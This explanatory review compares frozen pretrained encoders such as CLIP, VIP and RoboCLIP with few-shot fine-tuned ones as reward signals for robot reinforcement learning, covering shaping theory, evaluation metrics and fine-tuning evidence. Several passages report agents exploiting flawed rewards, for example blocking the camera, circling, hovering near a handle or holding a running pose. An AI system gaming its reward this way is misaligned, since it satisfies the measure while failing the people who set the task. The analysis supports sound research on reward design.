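# Few-shot in-domain fine-tuning of pretrained reward encoders compared with strict zero-shot use

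## How a pretrained encoder becomes a reward, and the ways to adapt it

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the control program of a robot arm, learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its policy (the rule that picks its actions) to collect more reward. In a simulator, a programmer can compute the reward from the exact position of every object. A real robot usually has to rely on a camera, and it is hard to write a formula that turns pixels into a measure of how well a towel is folded. In the early 2020s, researchers began to use networks already trained on internet pictures or videos of people, rewarding the agent for reaching states whose images the network places close to the goal. A network used in this way is a reward encoder.

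In strict zero-shot use, the user leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and defines the task with only a sentence or a goal image. In few-shot in-domain adaptation, the user first collects between one and a few dozen demonstrations or success labels per task from the agent's own environment, then uses them to change the encoder or small layers on top of it. Whether adaptation is worthwhile depends on how much the reward improves, how much generality the encoder loses, and whether the changed reward has new errors for a policy to exploit.

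### Embeddings and three encoders

An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that gives the image a position in space. Training determines which images land close together. The reward relies only on this closeness, so it depends on how the encoder was trained.

CLIP is the most widely used of these networks. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, computes the similarity of all N × N combinations, and adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the false ones. The encoders learn to map sentences and images into the same space, so a sentence can serve as a goal, but the training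 does not address time or action.

Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained R3M on Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of first-person video of activities such as cooking and assembling things. One part of the training loss pulls together the embeddings of frames that are close in time and pushes apart those of frames from distant moments or other videos. Another part trains the embedding to predict whether the change from an early frame to a later one fits the video's caption, and a penalty on large entries keeps the embedding compact. Nair and colleagues built R3M as a frozen perception module for a policy and did not design its distances to work as a reward.

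VIP, introduced in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022), uses the same kind of footage, without action labels or captions, but is designed to produce a reward directly. It treats every clip as an attempt to reach its own last frame, with an imaginary reward of −1 for each step before it gets there. The value of a frame is then minus the (discounted) number of steps left, and VIP equates that value with the negative distance between the frame's embedding and the last frame's. The loss pulls the first and last frames together and keeps neighbouring frames' distances to the last frame consistent to within one step. If this works, the distance to the goal falls smoothly along any video of the task being done competently.

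### Two ways to turn an embedding into a reward

The simplest reward is the goal similarity itself. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, pay the agent at each step the cosine of the angle between two CLIP embeddings:

$$S(o_t) = \frac{\phi(o_t)\cdot\psi(g)}{\|\phi(o_t)\|\,\|\psi(g)\|}$$

Here $\phi(o_t)$ is the embedding of the current camera image and $\psi(g)$ is the embedding of the goal, which may be a sentence or (with the image encoder) a picture. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. VIP uses the negative distance between them instead. The other basic reward is the change in the score $S$ from one frame to the next, $S(o_{t+1}) - S(o_t)$.

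An invented trajectory shows how they differ. A robot opens a drawer in five frames, and the encoder overrates frame 2, perhaps because the gripper covers the handle.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Goal similarity | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the raw similarity, the total is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.2. If the episode ends there, an agent that instead stays at frame 2 receives 0.5 per step and exceeds that total at the sixth frame (0.1 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.6). If the reward is the change in similarity, the steps give +0.4, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.5, which add up to 0.8, the last score minus the first. Staying at frame 2 then adds nothing, and an agent moving back and forth between frames 2 and 3 gains 0.2 and then loses it again.

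Taking differences does not repair a wrong score, though. For VIP, Ma and colleagues split the change reward into two pieces, with γ, a number just below 1, as the discount on future reward:

$$S(o_{t+1}) - S(o_t) = (1-\gamma)\,S(o_{t+1}) + \big[\gamma S(o_{t+1}) - S(o_t)\big]$$

The part in square brackets is a shaping term, which makes learning easier without changing the best policy. The rest is raw similarity times a constant, so in a task that doesn't stop early, both rewards have the same best policy. For example, if blocking the camera with the gripper happens to score 0.95, both rewards favour blocking the camera.

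### Shaping beside a true success signal

Shaping adds reward to guide an agent through a task whose real reward comes late, but it can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

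Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. Give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and add to the true reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The same policies are then optimal with and without the extra term. To see why, let $Q(s,a)$ be the best total reward obtainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Adding $F$ changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in that state, the ranking of actions does not change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any other kind of added reward can produce a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

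We can extend the drawer example with a sensor that gives a reward of 1 when the episode ends with the drawer open. With γ = 1 (no discounting), the theorem requires the state after the end of the episode to have a potential of 0. The intermediate potentials then cancel, so the shaping terms along any path from frame 1 to the end sum to −0.1. The path that blocks the camera gets a total of −0.1, and the path that opens the drawer gets 0.9. With the change in similarity as the only reward, blocking the camera would have scored higher, 0.85 to 0.8. An inaccurate score does less lasting harm as a shaping term because it biases what the agent explores first, but the true reward still determines which behavior is best.

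A bad encoder score can still slow learning for a long time when it is used as a shaping potential. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for a standard class of learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the learner's initial $Q$ estimates. A bad score therefore gives the agent bad initial estimates, which it must correct through experience. If those estimates are below the true values, the agent may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to reach the goal for the first time. Even a reasonable potential may not speed up learning much. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed, although the potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale better than ordinary shaping terms did.

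Many systems add raw similarity, rather than the safe form, to a sparse reward (1 on success, 0 otherwise), so the theorem does not cover them. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, give an example from a simulated door-opening task. The agent moved its gripper to roughly where the gripper should be after the door has opened, and stayed there without ever touching the handle. Because the agent never received the success reward, that reward could not correct its behavior.

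The guarantee also requires a true success signal, from a sensor or a person. Anyone who has that signal is no longer in the strict zero-shot setting and could use its labels to improve the encoder.

### Why people left the encoder alone

Using a frozen encoder has several advantages. Rocamonde and colleagues needed only one sentence per task, with no hand-written reward function or human ratings. For VIP, the user supplies a goal image, and the same fixed network can be used for tasks it was not trained on. Nair and colleagues argued that representations trained only on data from the target task fail to generalise, so each new task requires training from scratch. A frozen encoder also hasn't been fitted to a particular kitchen, camera angle or robot.

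An experiment by Ma and colleagues also gives direct evidence that small datasets are dangerous. They trained a VIP encoder from scratch on about 20 real-robot demonstrations per task, then used it for policy learning. The success rate was zero on all four tasks, and the hardware safety check cut off almost every action. With the same demonstrations, a frozen VIP encoder pretrained on human video succeeded 60 to 100 percent of the time. The experiment shows that about 20 demonstrations per task were too few to train a useful encoder from scratch. Because it tests doing without pretraining, it leaves open what happens when a pretrained encoder is fine-tuned on those demonstrations.

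### Degrees of adaptation

The mildest adaptation leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The user records one demonstration and uses its embedding as the goal instead of the embedding of a sentence, as in RoboCLIP (Sontakke et al., 2023). Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, class RoboCLIP as one-shot reward specification without fine-tuning and note that its reward is sparse. Using a demonstration removes the need to match text to images, but it does not correct any errors in how the encoder represents the scene.

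Putting examples in the prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires a different kind of network, a large vision-language model that reads images and text and writes text. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) give such a model the frames of a video in shuffled order, with the first frame as an anchor, and have it output a completion percentage for each. They shuffle the frames because the model tends to output steadily rising numbers when the frames are in their natural order, whatever the robot does. To adapt the model, they put one or more shuffled videos with correct percentages before the query. The correct percentage for frame *t* of a successful video with *T* frames is the progress label, *t*/*T*. The examples may come from other tasks, and even from videos of people.

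A head is a small trainable layer on a frozen encoder. Fu and colleagues put one two-layer network on CLIP-style image embeddings and another on the text embedding, and computed the cosine between their outputs. They trained on the agent's own attempts, using the sparse reward to sort them into successes and failures. The loss trains the networks to score frames from successes above frames from failures by a margin, and later frames of a success above earlier ones. Before the first success, there are no successful frames to rank, so they use the distance to a goal image instead. A head can reweight what the encoder already represents but cannot recover details that the frozen features have dropped.

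LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adapts the layers inside the network. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. LoRA is used mostly with general reward models, which are large vision-language models trained on many robot videos to output progress or success for any instruction. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, then adapted it to a new dataset with LoRA on a single graphics processor. The data are videos with progress labels or, for failed attempts, comparisons of which of two videos shows the task done better.

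Full fine-tuning updates every weight. In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) continued training whole CLIP-type encoders on captioned robot videos, using an objective that combines those of VIP and CLIP. Such training can teach the encoder new distinctions, but with little data it can also overwrite some that the encoder learned in pretraining.

Unlike the other ways to adapt an encoder, self-supervised updates at test time need no labels from the new environment, only the video the model is scoring. Ziakas and Russo keep CLIP frozen and place a small adaptation module and a head on top. At each frame, the module reconstructs one transformed copy of the CLIP features from another, and a single gradient step on the error updates its weights before the head outputs a progress value. The next frame starts from the updated weights, so each score depends on the earlier frames as well as the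 current one. This matters for reward shaping because the theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes a potential that depends on the state alone.

The names of these methods are a poor guide to how much data they used. According to Liang and colleagues, the Robo-Dopamine model requires one-shot fine-tuning for each task, while their own fine-tuning experiment uses 11,000 trajectories. The *LIV* paper describes fine-tuning on small datasets. Its simulated-kitchen set has 12,500 steps, or about 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks at 50 steps per demonstration. Its real-robot set has 100 demonstrations for each of nine tasks, and its largest set has a million steps of random actions. Ziakas and Russo call their method zero-shot, which is true of the test tasks, but the module and head were first trained on 2,986 expert demonstrations. The "few-shot" results for VIP refer to 20 demonstrations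 used to train the policy, not the reward. A finding that fine-tuning helps means little without the number of demonstrations or labels, per task or in total, and whether they were used to train the reward or the policy.

### The measures, on five frames

Value-order correlation (VOC) is the correlation between predicted progress and the true order of frames in a successful video. It runs from −1 to 1. Ma and colleagues introduced it, for the prompting method, as a rank correlation. In the drawer illustration the five scores have ranks 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. They differ from the frame numbers by 0, 2, −1, −1, 0, and the squares of these differences sum to 6, so

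$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{36}{120} = 0.70$$

Liang and colleagues also report VOC, but they compute it as a Pearson correlation, using the scores themselves instead of their ranks. On the same five frames, this gives $1.50/\sqrt{10 \times 0.352} = 0.80$. VOC figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable. This problem is separate from the measure's insensitivity to failed attempts.

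Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The five frames make ten pairs. The scores put eight in the right order and two in the wrong order (frame 2 outscores frames 3 and 4), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Liang and colleagues use a variant called tau-a, which counts tied pairs in the denominator but not in the numerator. They apply it to whole attempts rather than frames, comparing the final scores of failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at one task. If those scores were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively, two of the three pairs would be in the right order and tau would be (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

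AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Frames 4 and 5 show an open drawer and frames 1 to 3 do not, which makes six pairs. The positive frame scores higher in every pair except frame 4 (0.4) against frame 2 (0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Researchers usually compute it over whole attempts, with one score and one success label for each.

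The policy success rate is the share of test episodes in which the trained agent does the task, and it is the only one of these measures that requires training a policy. It depends on how success is defined. The invented trajectory is a success if judged by the state of the drawer at the end. It would fail under the rule Rocamonde and colleagues use for their humanoid tasks, which requires the agent to perform the task in at least half of the time steps, because it does so in only two of five frames. Real-robot success rates are also coarse. The VIP tests used 10 episodes per task, so one episode changes the rate by 10 points, and even with 17 successes in 20 episodes the standard error is about 8 points. A policy can also learn a worse habit while its success rate rises. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training on a reward that did separate successes from failures increased policies' task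 success but also taught them to act on the wrong object.

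## Experiments with frozen encoders: what zero-shot use achieves

Supporters of strict zero-shot use point to the effort it saves. They also predict that rewards built on frozen encoders will improve as encoders keep improving for reasons unrelated to robots, until nobody needs to adapt the encoders. The experiments that started this line of argument date from 2022 and 2023, and most use CLIP.

### Finding finished tasks in a simulated kitchen

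Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, began with a test that needs no policy. They took recorded attempts at a task in a simulated kitchen, such as opening a microwave, ranked all the frames by their similarity to a goal, and counted how many of the top 25 showed the task done. Instead of comparing a frame with the goal directly, they compared two changes:

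$$\cos\big(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\;\psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the frozen encoder, $X_0$ and $X_t$ are the first and current frames, and $G_0$ and $G_f$ show an object before and after the task. Subtracting the starting point removes much of what the two scenes don't share, such as the colour of the cupboards. With CLIP as the encoder, the results depended heavily on the kind of goal:

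| Goal given as | Top 25 frames showing the task done |
|---|---|
| Image from the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| Image from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawing | 41.9% |
| Sentence | 9.8% |
| (Random choice of frames) | 11.4% |

When the pool mixed frames from all the kitchen tasks, the four figures fell to 77, 37, 17 and 0 percent. The 37 percent is still about 14 times chance, but sentences were useless in both versions. The best row relies on a picture that is in effect one labelled success from the target environment. Somebody has to do the task in that kitchen to get the picture, which, as Cui and colleagues point out, defeats the purpose of an autonomous robot.

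On real videos of people opening things, CLIP found the right frames 47 percent of the time, while two encoders trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of photographs than CLIP's training set, reached 90 percent. CLIP had been the best of the three in the simulated kitchen. A user would therefore need some labelled frames to choose between frozen encoders.

The similarity worked reasonably well as a reward. A policy trained with this reward on a fixed set of mediocre attempts, using internet images as goals, reached 91 percent of an expert's return, while a policy that copied the same data reached 81 percent. The 91 percent figure comes from goal images selected for high similarity. The method also needed tasks that change an object's appearance, not just its position, and often a camera view with the robot arm removed.

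### A humanoid trained from single sentences

Sentences worked much better for Rocamonde and colleagues, who used larger CLIP models and trained policies from scratch on the similarity alone. They mainly tested a simulated humanoid on eight tasks, each defined by the first prompt they tried, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of them watched 100 episodes per task and judged them by the half-of-all-steps rule described earlier.

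Kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits all had a success rate of 100 percent. Hands on hips reached 64 percent. Standing on one leg and crossing the arms both stayed at 0, and further work on prompts and settings did not help much. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the humanoid has round feet. Hands on hips and crossed arms look a lot like ordinary standing, and they think CLIP cannot distinguish these poses from it. These are respectable results given that each task was described in one sentence. The team also picked the final policies by their CLIP reward, without a separate success signal.

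They did change the environment, however. With the simulator's standard colours and camera, kneeling succeeded 36 percent of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91 percent, and a better camera position raised it to 100 percent. In a simpler benchmark, in which a car has to climb a hill, training failed with plain line-drawing graphics and succeeded once the hill and the car had realistic textures. These changes bring the environment closer to the encoder's training data instead of adapting the encoder to the environment. Such changes are easy to make in a simulator but not in a real workshop.

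### Goal-baseline regularisation

Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed a way to make the encoder ignore irrelevant details without training it. The user writes a second, neutral sentence, for instance "a humanoid robot". Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the current image, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through **b** and **g**. The reward is

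$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line nearest to **s**. With α = 0 this is just the cosine similarity, because $\tfrac12\|\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\|^2 = 1 - \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ for vectors of length 1. To see what larger values do, let $t$ be the position of the nearest point along the line (0 at the baseline, 1 at the goal) and $d$ the distance from **s** to the line. By Pythagoras, the formula becomes

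$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(1-t)^2\,\|\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b}\|^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\,d^2\Big]$$

The first term measures progress from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". The second measures every other difference between the image and the goal, such as the colour of the floor, and raising α shrinks this term. At α = 0.5 those differences count a quarter as much, and at α = 1 they don't count at all. The two short descriptions may miss something that matters, and a high α would then discard it along with the irrelevant differences, which is why α is a tunable setting.

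The technique smoothed the reward for the textured hill and brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, mostly for the smaller encoders. But the humanoid got its five perfect scores without it, and on the three weaker tasks α = 0.2 made little difference and higher values made the policies worse. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports a harder test on MiniGrid, a set of puzzles in which the agent is a red triangle on a grid. With the regularised CLIP reward, the agent made no progress on any of the tasks tried. This is consistent with the texture experiments, since very few captioned photographs look like a triangle on a grid.

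### The argument from scale

Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models of increasing size to study the effect of scale. They used the EPIC distance to measure how well each model's reward agreed with human labels of kneeling and non-kneeling frames. For tasks of this kind, the distance equals $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where ρ is the correlation between reward and label, so 0 means perfect agreement and 0.71 means no correlation. The distance fell steadily as model size increased, but the policy success rate was 0 percent with each of the three smaller models and 100 percent with the largest.

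*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reports a similar trend in a simulated house where an agent has to find, lift and move objects. The reward is 1 when CLIP scores the goal sentence above a list of other possible goals by a wide enough margin, and 0 otherwise. Scaling CLIP from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made this reward more accurate on recorded attempts, and agents trained with it did better on goals they had not trained on. Baumli and colleagues concluded that as these models improve, it may become possible to train generalist agents without fine-tuning the reward for a task or domain.

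The argument is that the failures come from weak encoders, that larger encoders make better rewards, and that larger encoders will come anyway. Each step has some support, but not enough to state the argument confidently. The humanoid scaling result covers one task and two training runs per model. In *VLM-RM*, a post about the work, the team say that human evaluation was too expensive to repeat for other tasks, but that they would expect similar results. The tasks that failed had already used the largest public CLIP model. Because success jumped from 0 to 100 percent between two model sizes, a user with a new task cannot tell beforehand whether today's encoder is large enough.

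Some failures also come from the design of the reward, so a bigger image encoder would not remove them. A single frame's similarity score contains no information about what happened before that frame. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having models match more than 4,000 videos of household, Minecraft and real-world tasks to descriptions. CLIP recognised objects well but had more trouble telling whether a light was on or off. When the descriptions differed only in the order of the actions, it barely beat guessing the most common answer. ViCLIP, an encoder built for video, did no better on order.

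Rocamonde and colleagues' own conclusions are more qualified than the argument built on their results. They call fine-tuning for specific environments "a natural next step" and expect some misspecified rewards to remain even with better models, because one sentence often leaves out part of what a person wants.

### One video as the goal

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes rewards from video, which can show motion that a single frame cannot. It uses a frozen video encoder, S3D, pretrained on clips of people doing everyday activities, with no robots. At the end of each episode, the encoder turns the whole episode, cut down to 32 frames, into a single vector. The agent's only reward is the dot product of that vector and the goal's vector. The goal may be a sentence, a video of a person or one demonstration by the robot. Using a robot demonstration is the mildest form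 of adaptation described earlier, not strict zero-shot use.

Sontakke and colleagues compared the RoboCLIP reward with two established methods for learning a reward from demonstrations, GAIL and AIRL. Each method used one demonstration, and GAIL and AIRL also used the exact positions of objects. Policies trained on the RoboCLIP reward still scored two to three times as high. In the simulated kitchen, policies learned to move a kettle and open two kinds of cabinet from a single robot video.

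The agents also copied mannerisms. One demonstrator twirled their wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The trained policy also twirled, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The similarity evidently captures how a motion looks at least as much as what it achieves. More demonstrations made the results worse, probably because the method averages their vectors, and the average may not resemble the vector of any good video.

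When they replaced the video encoder with ordinary CLIP, which compared the last frame of the episode with a sentence, performance was very poor. They attribute this to the lack of motion information. That is plausible, but CLIP also had different training data and no goal video, so the test does not isolate the effect of motion information.

The RoboCLIP experiments include fine-tuning, but only of the policy. On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup, a policy trained with the reward alone moved the arm to the object but did not complete the task. Sontakke and colleagues then trained the policy further on one demonstration with recorded actions, which improved its returns by about 200 percent. The reward encoder stayed frozen, so this gain is not evidence about adapting rewards. The researchers also chose the best policy from each training run by its true task reward, which a user without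 a success signal could not do.

### A later test of both methods

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, ran both rewards on a more demanding simulated humanoid, adding each to the ordinary task reward. These are average returns over three training runs, out of a maximum of 1,000, for five of their nine tasks:

| Task | Task reward only | With CLIP similarity | With RoboCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
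| Stand | 577 | 729 | 850 |
| Balance (simple) | 257 | 654 | 216 |
| Sit (simple) | 822 | 294 | 554 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 | 494 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 501 |

The spread between runs was large, so the smaller differences mean little, but the collapse on running is unlikely to be chance. Running has no single correct pose, and an agent rewarded for looking like a picture of running scores highest by holding the pose that matches the word. CLIP similarity helped with standing and balancing, where the goal is a pose, but even sitting got worse. Luo and colleagues added the scores directly rather than as potential-based shaping, so the scores could change which behavior was optimal for the original task.

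The test may understate what the older method can do in its full form, because it used ViT-H-14, a CLIP model one size smaller than the one used in the successful kneeling experiment. To save computing time, Luo and colleagues also computed CLIP scores only occasionally and fitted a separate network to them.

### What has replaced CLIP similarity

By 2026 CLIP similarity had mostly become a baseline for newer methods. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) includes it as one, but leaves out RoboCLIP because earlier work reported that it did poorly under comparable conditions. CLIP-style rewards also fail on many of the robot-arm tasks in the Meta-World benchmark. People still use the approach because it is fast. According to *Reward-Zero* (2026), CLIP scores a frame in about 5 milliseconds, while a model that writes a caption first takes about 2 seconds, which matters when training needs millions of scores. In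 a very small test, CLIP recognised 13 of 18 steps forward, and the best captioning set-up recognised 12.

Two kinds of system have taken its place, and the first is the general reward model. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on robot videos, found that none did well across tasks, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones. The second is a large general-purpose model that is given a prompt but no robot training, and zero-shot use now takes this form.

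Asking such a model directly for a reward can fail. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, showed GPT-5.3 a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that rewarded any change in the pixels. Their solution separates description from scoring. The model first describes the video, given a list of the objects in the scene but not the instruction. In a separate call, it writes down what success would look like and scores the description against that. On a real robot arm that kept picking up a toy ice cream cone instead of a banana, training on this reward raised success from 10 to 100 percent in about 90 minutes.

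The argument from scale looks stronger here than it did for CLIP. Memmel and colleagues tried 28 models from four families, and the more capable ones were better at ranking good attempts above bad ones. With the newest models, their method outscored reward models trained on robot data. But scale helped only with a suitable procedure. TOPReward, which scores a video by the probability that a model answers "True" when asked whether the video matches the instruction, got worse with more capable models. The prompted models are also slow and expensive, and they do poorly on anything hard to put into words, such as an exact distance.

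### The comparison the early studies left out

The experiments of 2022 and 2023 provide good evidence that a frozen encoder can often specify a task, such as kneeling, without fine-tuning. This works when the scene resembles ordinary photographs and the task ends in a state that looks clearly different from everything else the agent might do, which rules out tasks like crossing the arms.

These experiments don't show whether a few labels would have done better, because none compared the frozen encoder with the same encoder trained on a few labels. Rocamonde and colleagues had suitable data, since they had labelled frames by hand as kneeling or not kneeling to measure the EPIC distance, but they used the labels only to evaluate the reward. We don't know whether a small head fitted to similar labels would have separated crossed arms from plain standing. Cui and colleagues came a little closer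 to this comparison by varying the number of goal images. They found that more images generally helped, but the images came from the internet and the encoder stayed frozen.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to rewrite the prompt for a frozen vision-language reward model, mainly to stop it from classifying failures as successes. On a range of simulated robot tasks, the rewritten prompts outperform existing zero-shot rewards. A few demonstrations can therefore help even when every weight stays frozen, but this result doesn't show whether changing the weights would help more.

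## Theory and image-classification evidence on fine-tuning with few examples

Image-classification researchers have made the comparison that the early reward experiments left out, often with CLIP itself. They tune an encoder on labelled images from one collection, then measure its accuracy on new images from that collection (familiar data) and on images of the same kinds of things that look different, such as sketches or satellite pictures of another continent (shifted data). For a reward encoder, familiar data would come from the kitchen where the user recorded the demonstrations. Shifted data might come from another kitchen, a new camera angle, or a robot that behaves unlike the demonstrator.

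### Forty images and 512 dimensions

Suppose a user labels 40 camera images as "drawer open" or "drawer shut", and the encoder turns each image into 512 numbers. A linear head multiplies these numbers by 512 weights, adds up the results, and answers "open" if the sum is positive. Write the embeddings as the rows of a 40 × 512 matrix $X$ and the labels as a list $y$ of +1s and −1s. The head gets every image right if its weights $w$ satisfy

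$$Xw = y$$

This is 40 equations with 512 unknowns. If no embedding is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for every possible $y$. The head can then fit any of the $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) ways to label the images, including random labels, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that it has learned anything about drawers. For each labelling, the solutions form a 472-dimensional space, and solutions that give the same outputs on the 40 training images can give completely different outputs on the next one. Tuning the encoder as well adds many millions of adjustable weights.

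The usual reply is that regularisation penalises large weights, so training favours solutions with small ones. If the pretrained encoder already places open drawers in one region and shut drawers in another, small weights are enough to separate them, and those weights will probably classify new images correctly too. Labels assigned by coin toss would need much larger weights, because images that lie close together would need opposite labels. On this view, the quality of the pretrained features matters more than the number of dimensions.

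An experiment with nearly the same numbers partly supports the reply. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP 16 labelled images of tissue with tumour cells and 16 without. Before any training on these images, CLIP classified 56.5 percent of new images correctly. A head on the frozen features reached 64.4 percent, and tuning the whole image encoder reached 71.6 percent, with a reported uncertainty of 4 or 5 points. So the 32 labels helped, and changing the encoder helped more than adding a head, but both results are far below the 100 percent that a head can reach on the training images.

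Choosing the strength of regularisation also takes labels. Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* that leading few-shot methods beat a simple linear head only when researchers tuned the settings for each task on a large set of labelled images. If someone with only 40 labelled images holds back 10 to compare settings, and the true accuracy is 80 percent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Frames from a robot video also provide less information than the same number of separate photographs, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Later planning experiments on FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen, found that overfitting is a problem for reward encoders.

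### How fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning can also do damage when there is plenty of data and the classifier does well on new familiar images. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how with a simplified network. The encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns an image $x$ into features $Bx$, and the head is a list of weights $v$, so the prediction is $v^\top Bx$. For one training image with the correct answer $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

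$$\nabla_B = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\; v\,x^\top$$

At the start, the head is random or zero, so its predictions are wrong even if the features are excellent. The bracketed term is therefore large, and training changes the encoder as well as the head. The change to $B$ is always a multiple of $v\,x^\top$, so $Bu$ stays the same for any direction $u$ orthogonal to $x$, where $x^\top u = 0$. With many training images, the encoder changes only in the directions those images span, while the head adjusts to the changed features. When a shifted image has content in other directions, the head applies its new weights to features that have not changed.

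For example, suppose each image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained encoder computes $x_1 + x_2$, which is ideal because the head only has to multiply by 2. Every training image has $x_2 = 0$. With the encoder frozen, the head learns to multiply by 2 and gives the correct answer for every image, including those where $x_2$ is not 0.

If we now train both parts, starting with a head of 0, the encoder's weight on $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.60 and the head rises to 1.25. (With very small training steps, the square of this weight minus the square of the head stays at 1, which determines their final values.) The product of the weight and the head is then 2, so the model gets the training images right. But the encoder's weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so the output for the image (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early would not help, because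 the head is smaller earlier in training and the output for that image would be even further from 2.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues recommend fitting the head first with the encoder frozen, then tuning everything. In the example, the head starts the second stage at 2, where the error is already zero, so no parameters change. Real features are imperfect, so some error remains for the encoder to correct, but far less of the encoder's change comes from a bad head.

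For linear networks of this kind, Kumar and colleagues proved a lower limit on the shifted error of full fine-tuning that holds throughout training and increases with the misalignment of the initial head. They also proved that as the pretrained features approach perfection, the shifted error of a head trained on a frozen encoder becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. This second result assumes that the training images span more dimensions than the encoder has features. Forty images and 512 features violate that assumption, and 40 images cannot determine a 512-dimensional head. The theory therefore describes one way full fine-tuning does harm, but it doesn't prove that freezing the encoder is safer when examples are few.

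The experiments covered six classification tasks and ten shifted test sets. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only, encoder frozen | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The largest gap came from training on sketches and testing on photographs, paintings and clip art, where full tuning scored 55.5 percent and the head alone 79.7. Full tuning beat the head alone on only two of the ten shifted test sets, both built to resemble the training set closely. Kumar and colleagues also tested early stopping, using the shifted test labels to choose the best stopping point for each method. Full tuning still scored lower, at 61.3 percent against 67.1 for the head alone.

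The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. On an animal-recognition task, full tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is small, though it has the predicted sign, so the "other directions" do not stay fixed in a deep network as they do in the linear model. Fitting the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001, which is more consistent with the explanation.

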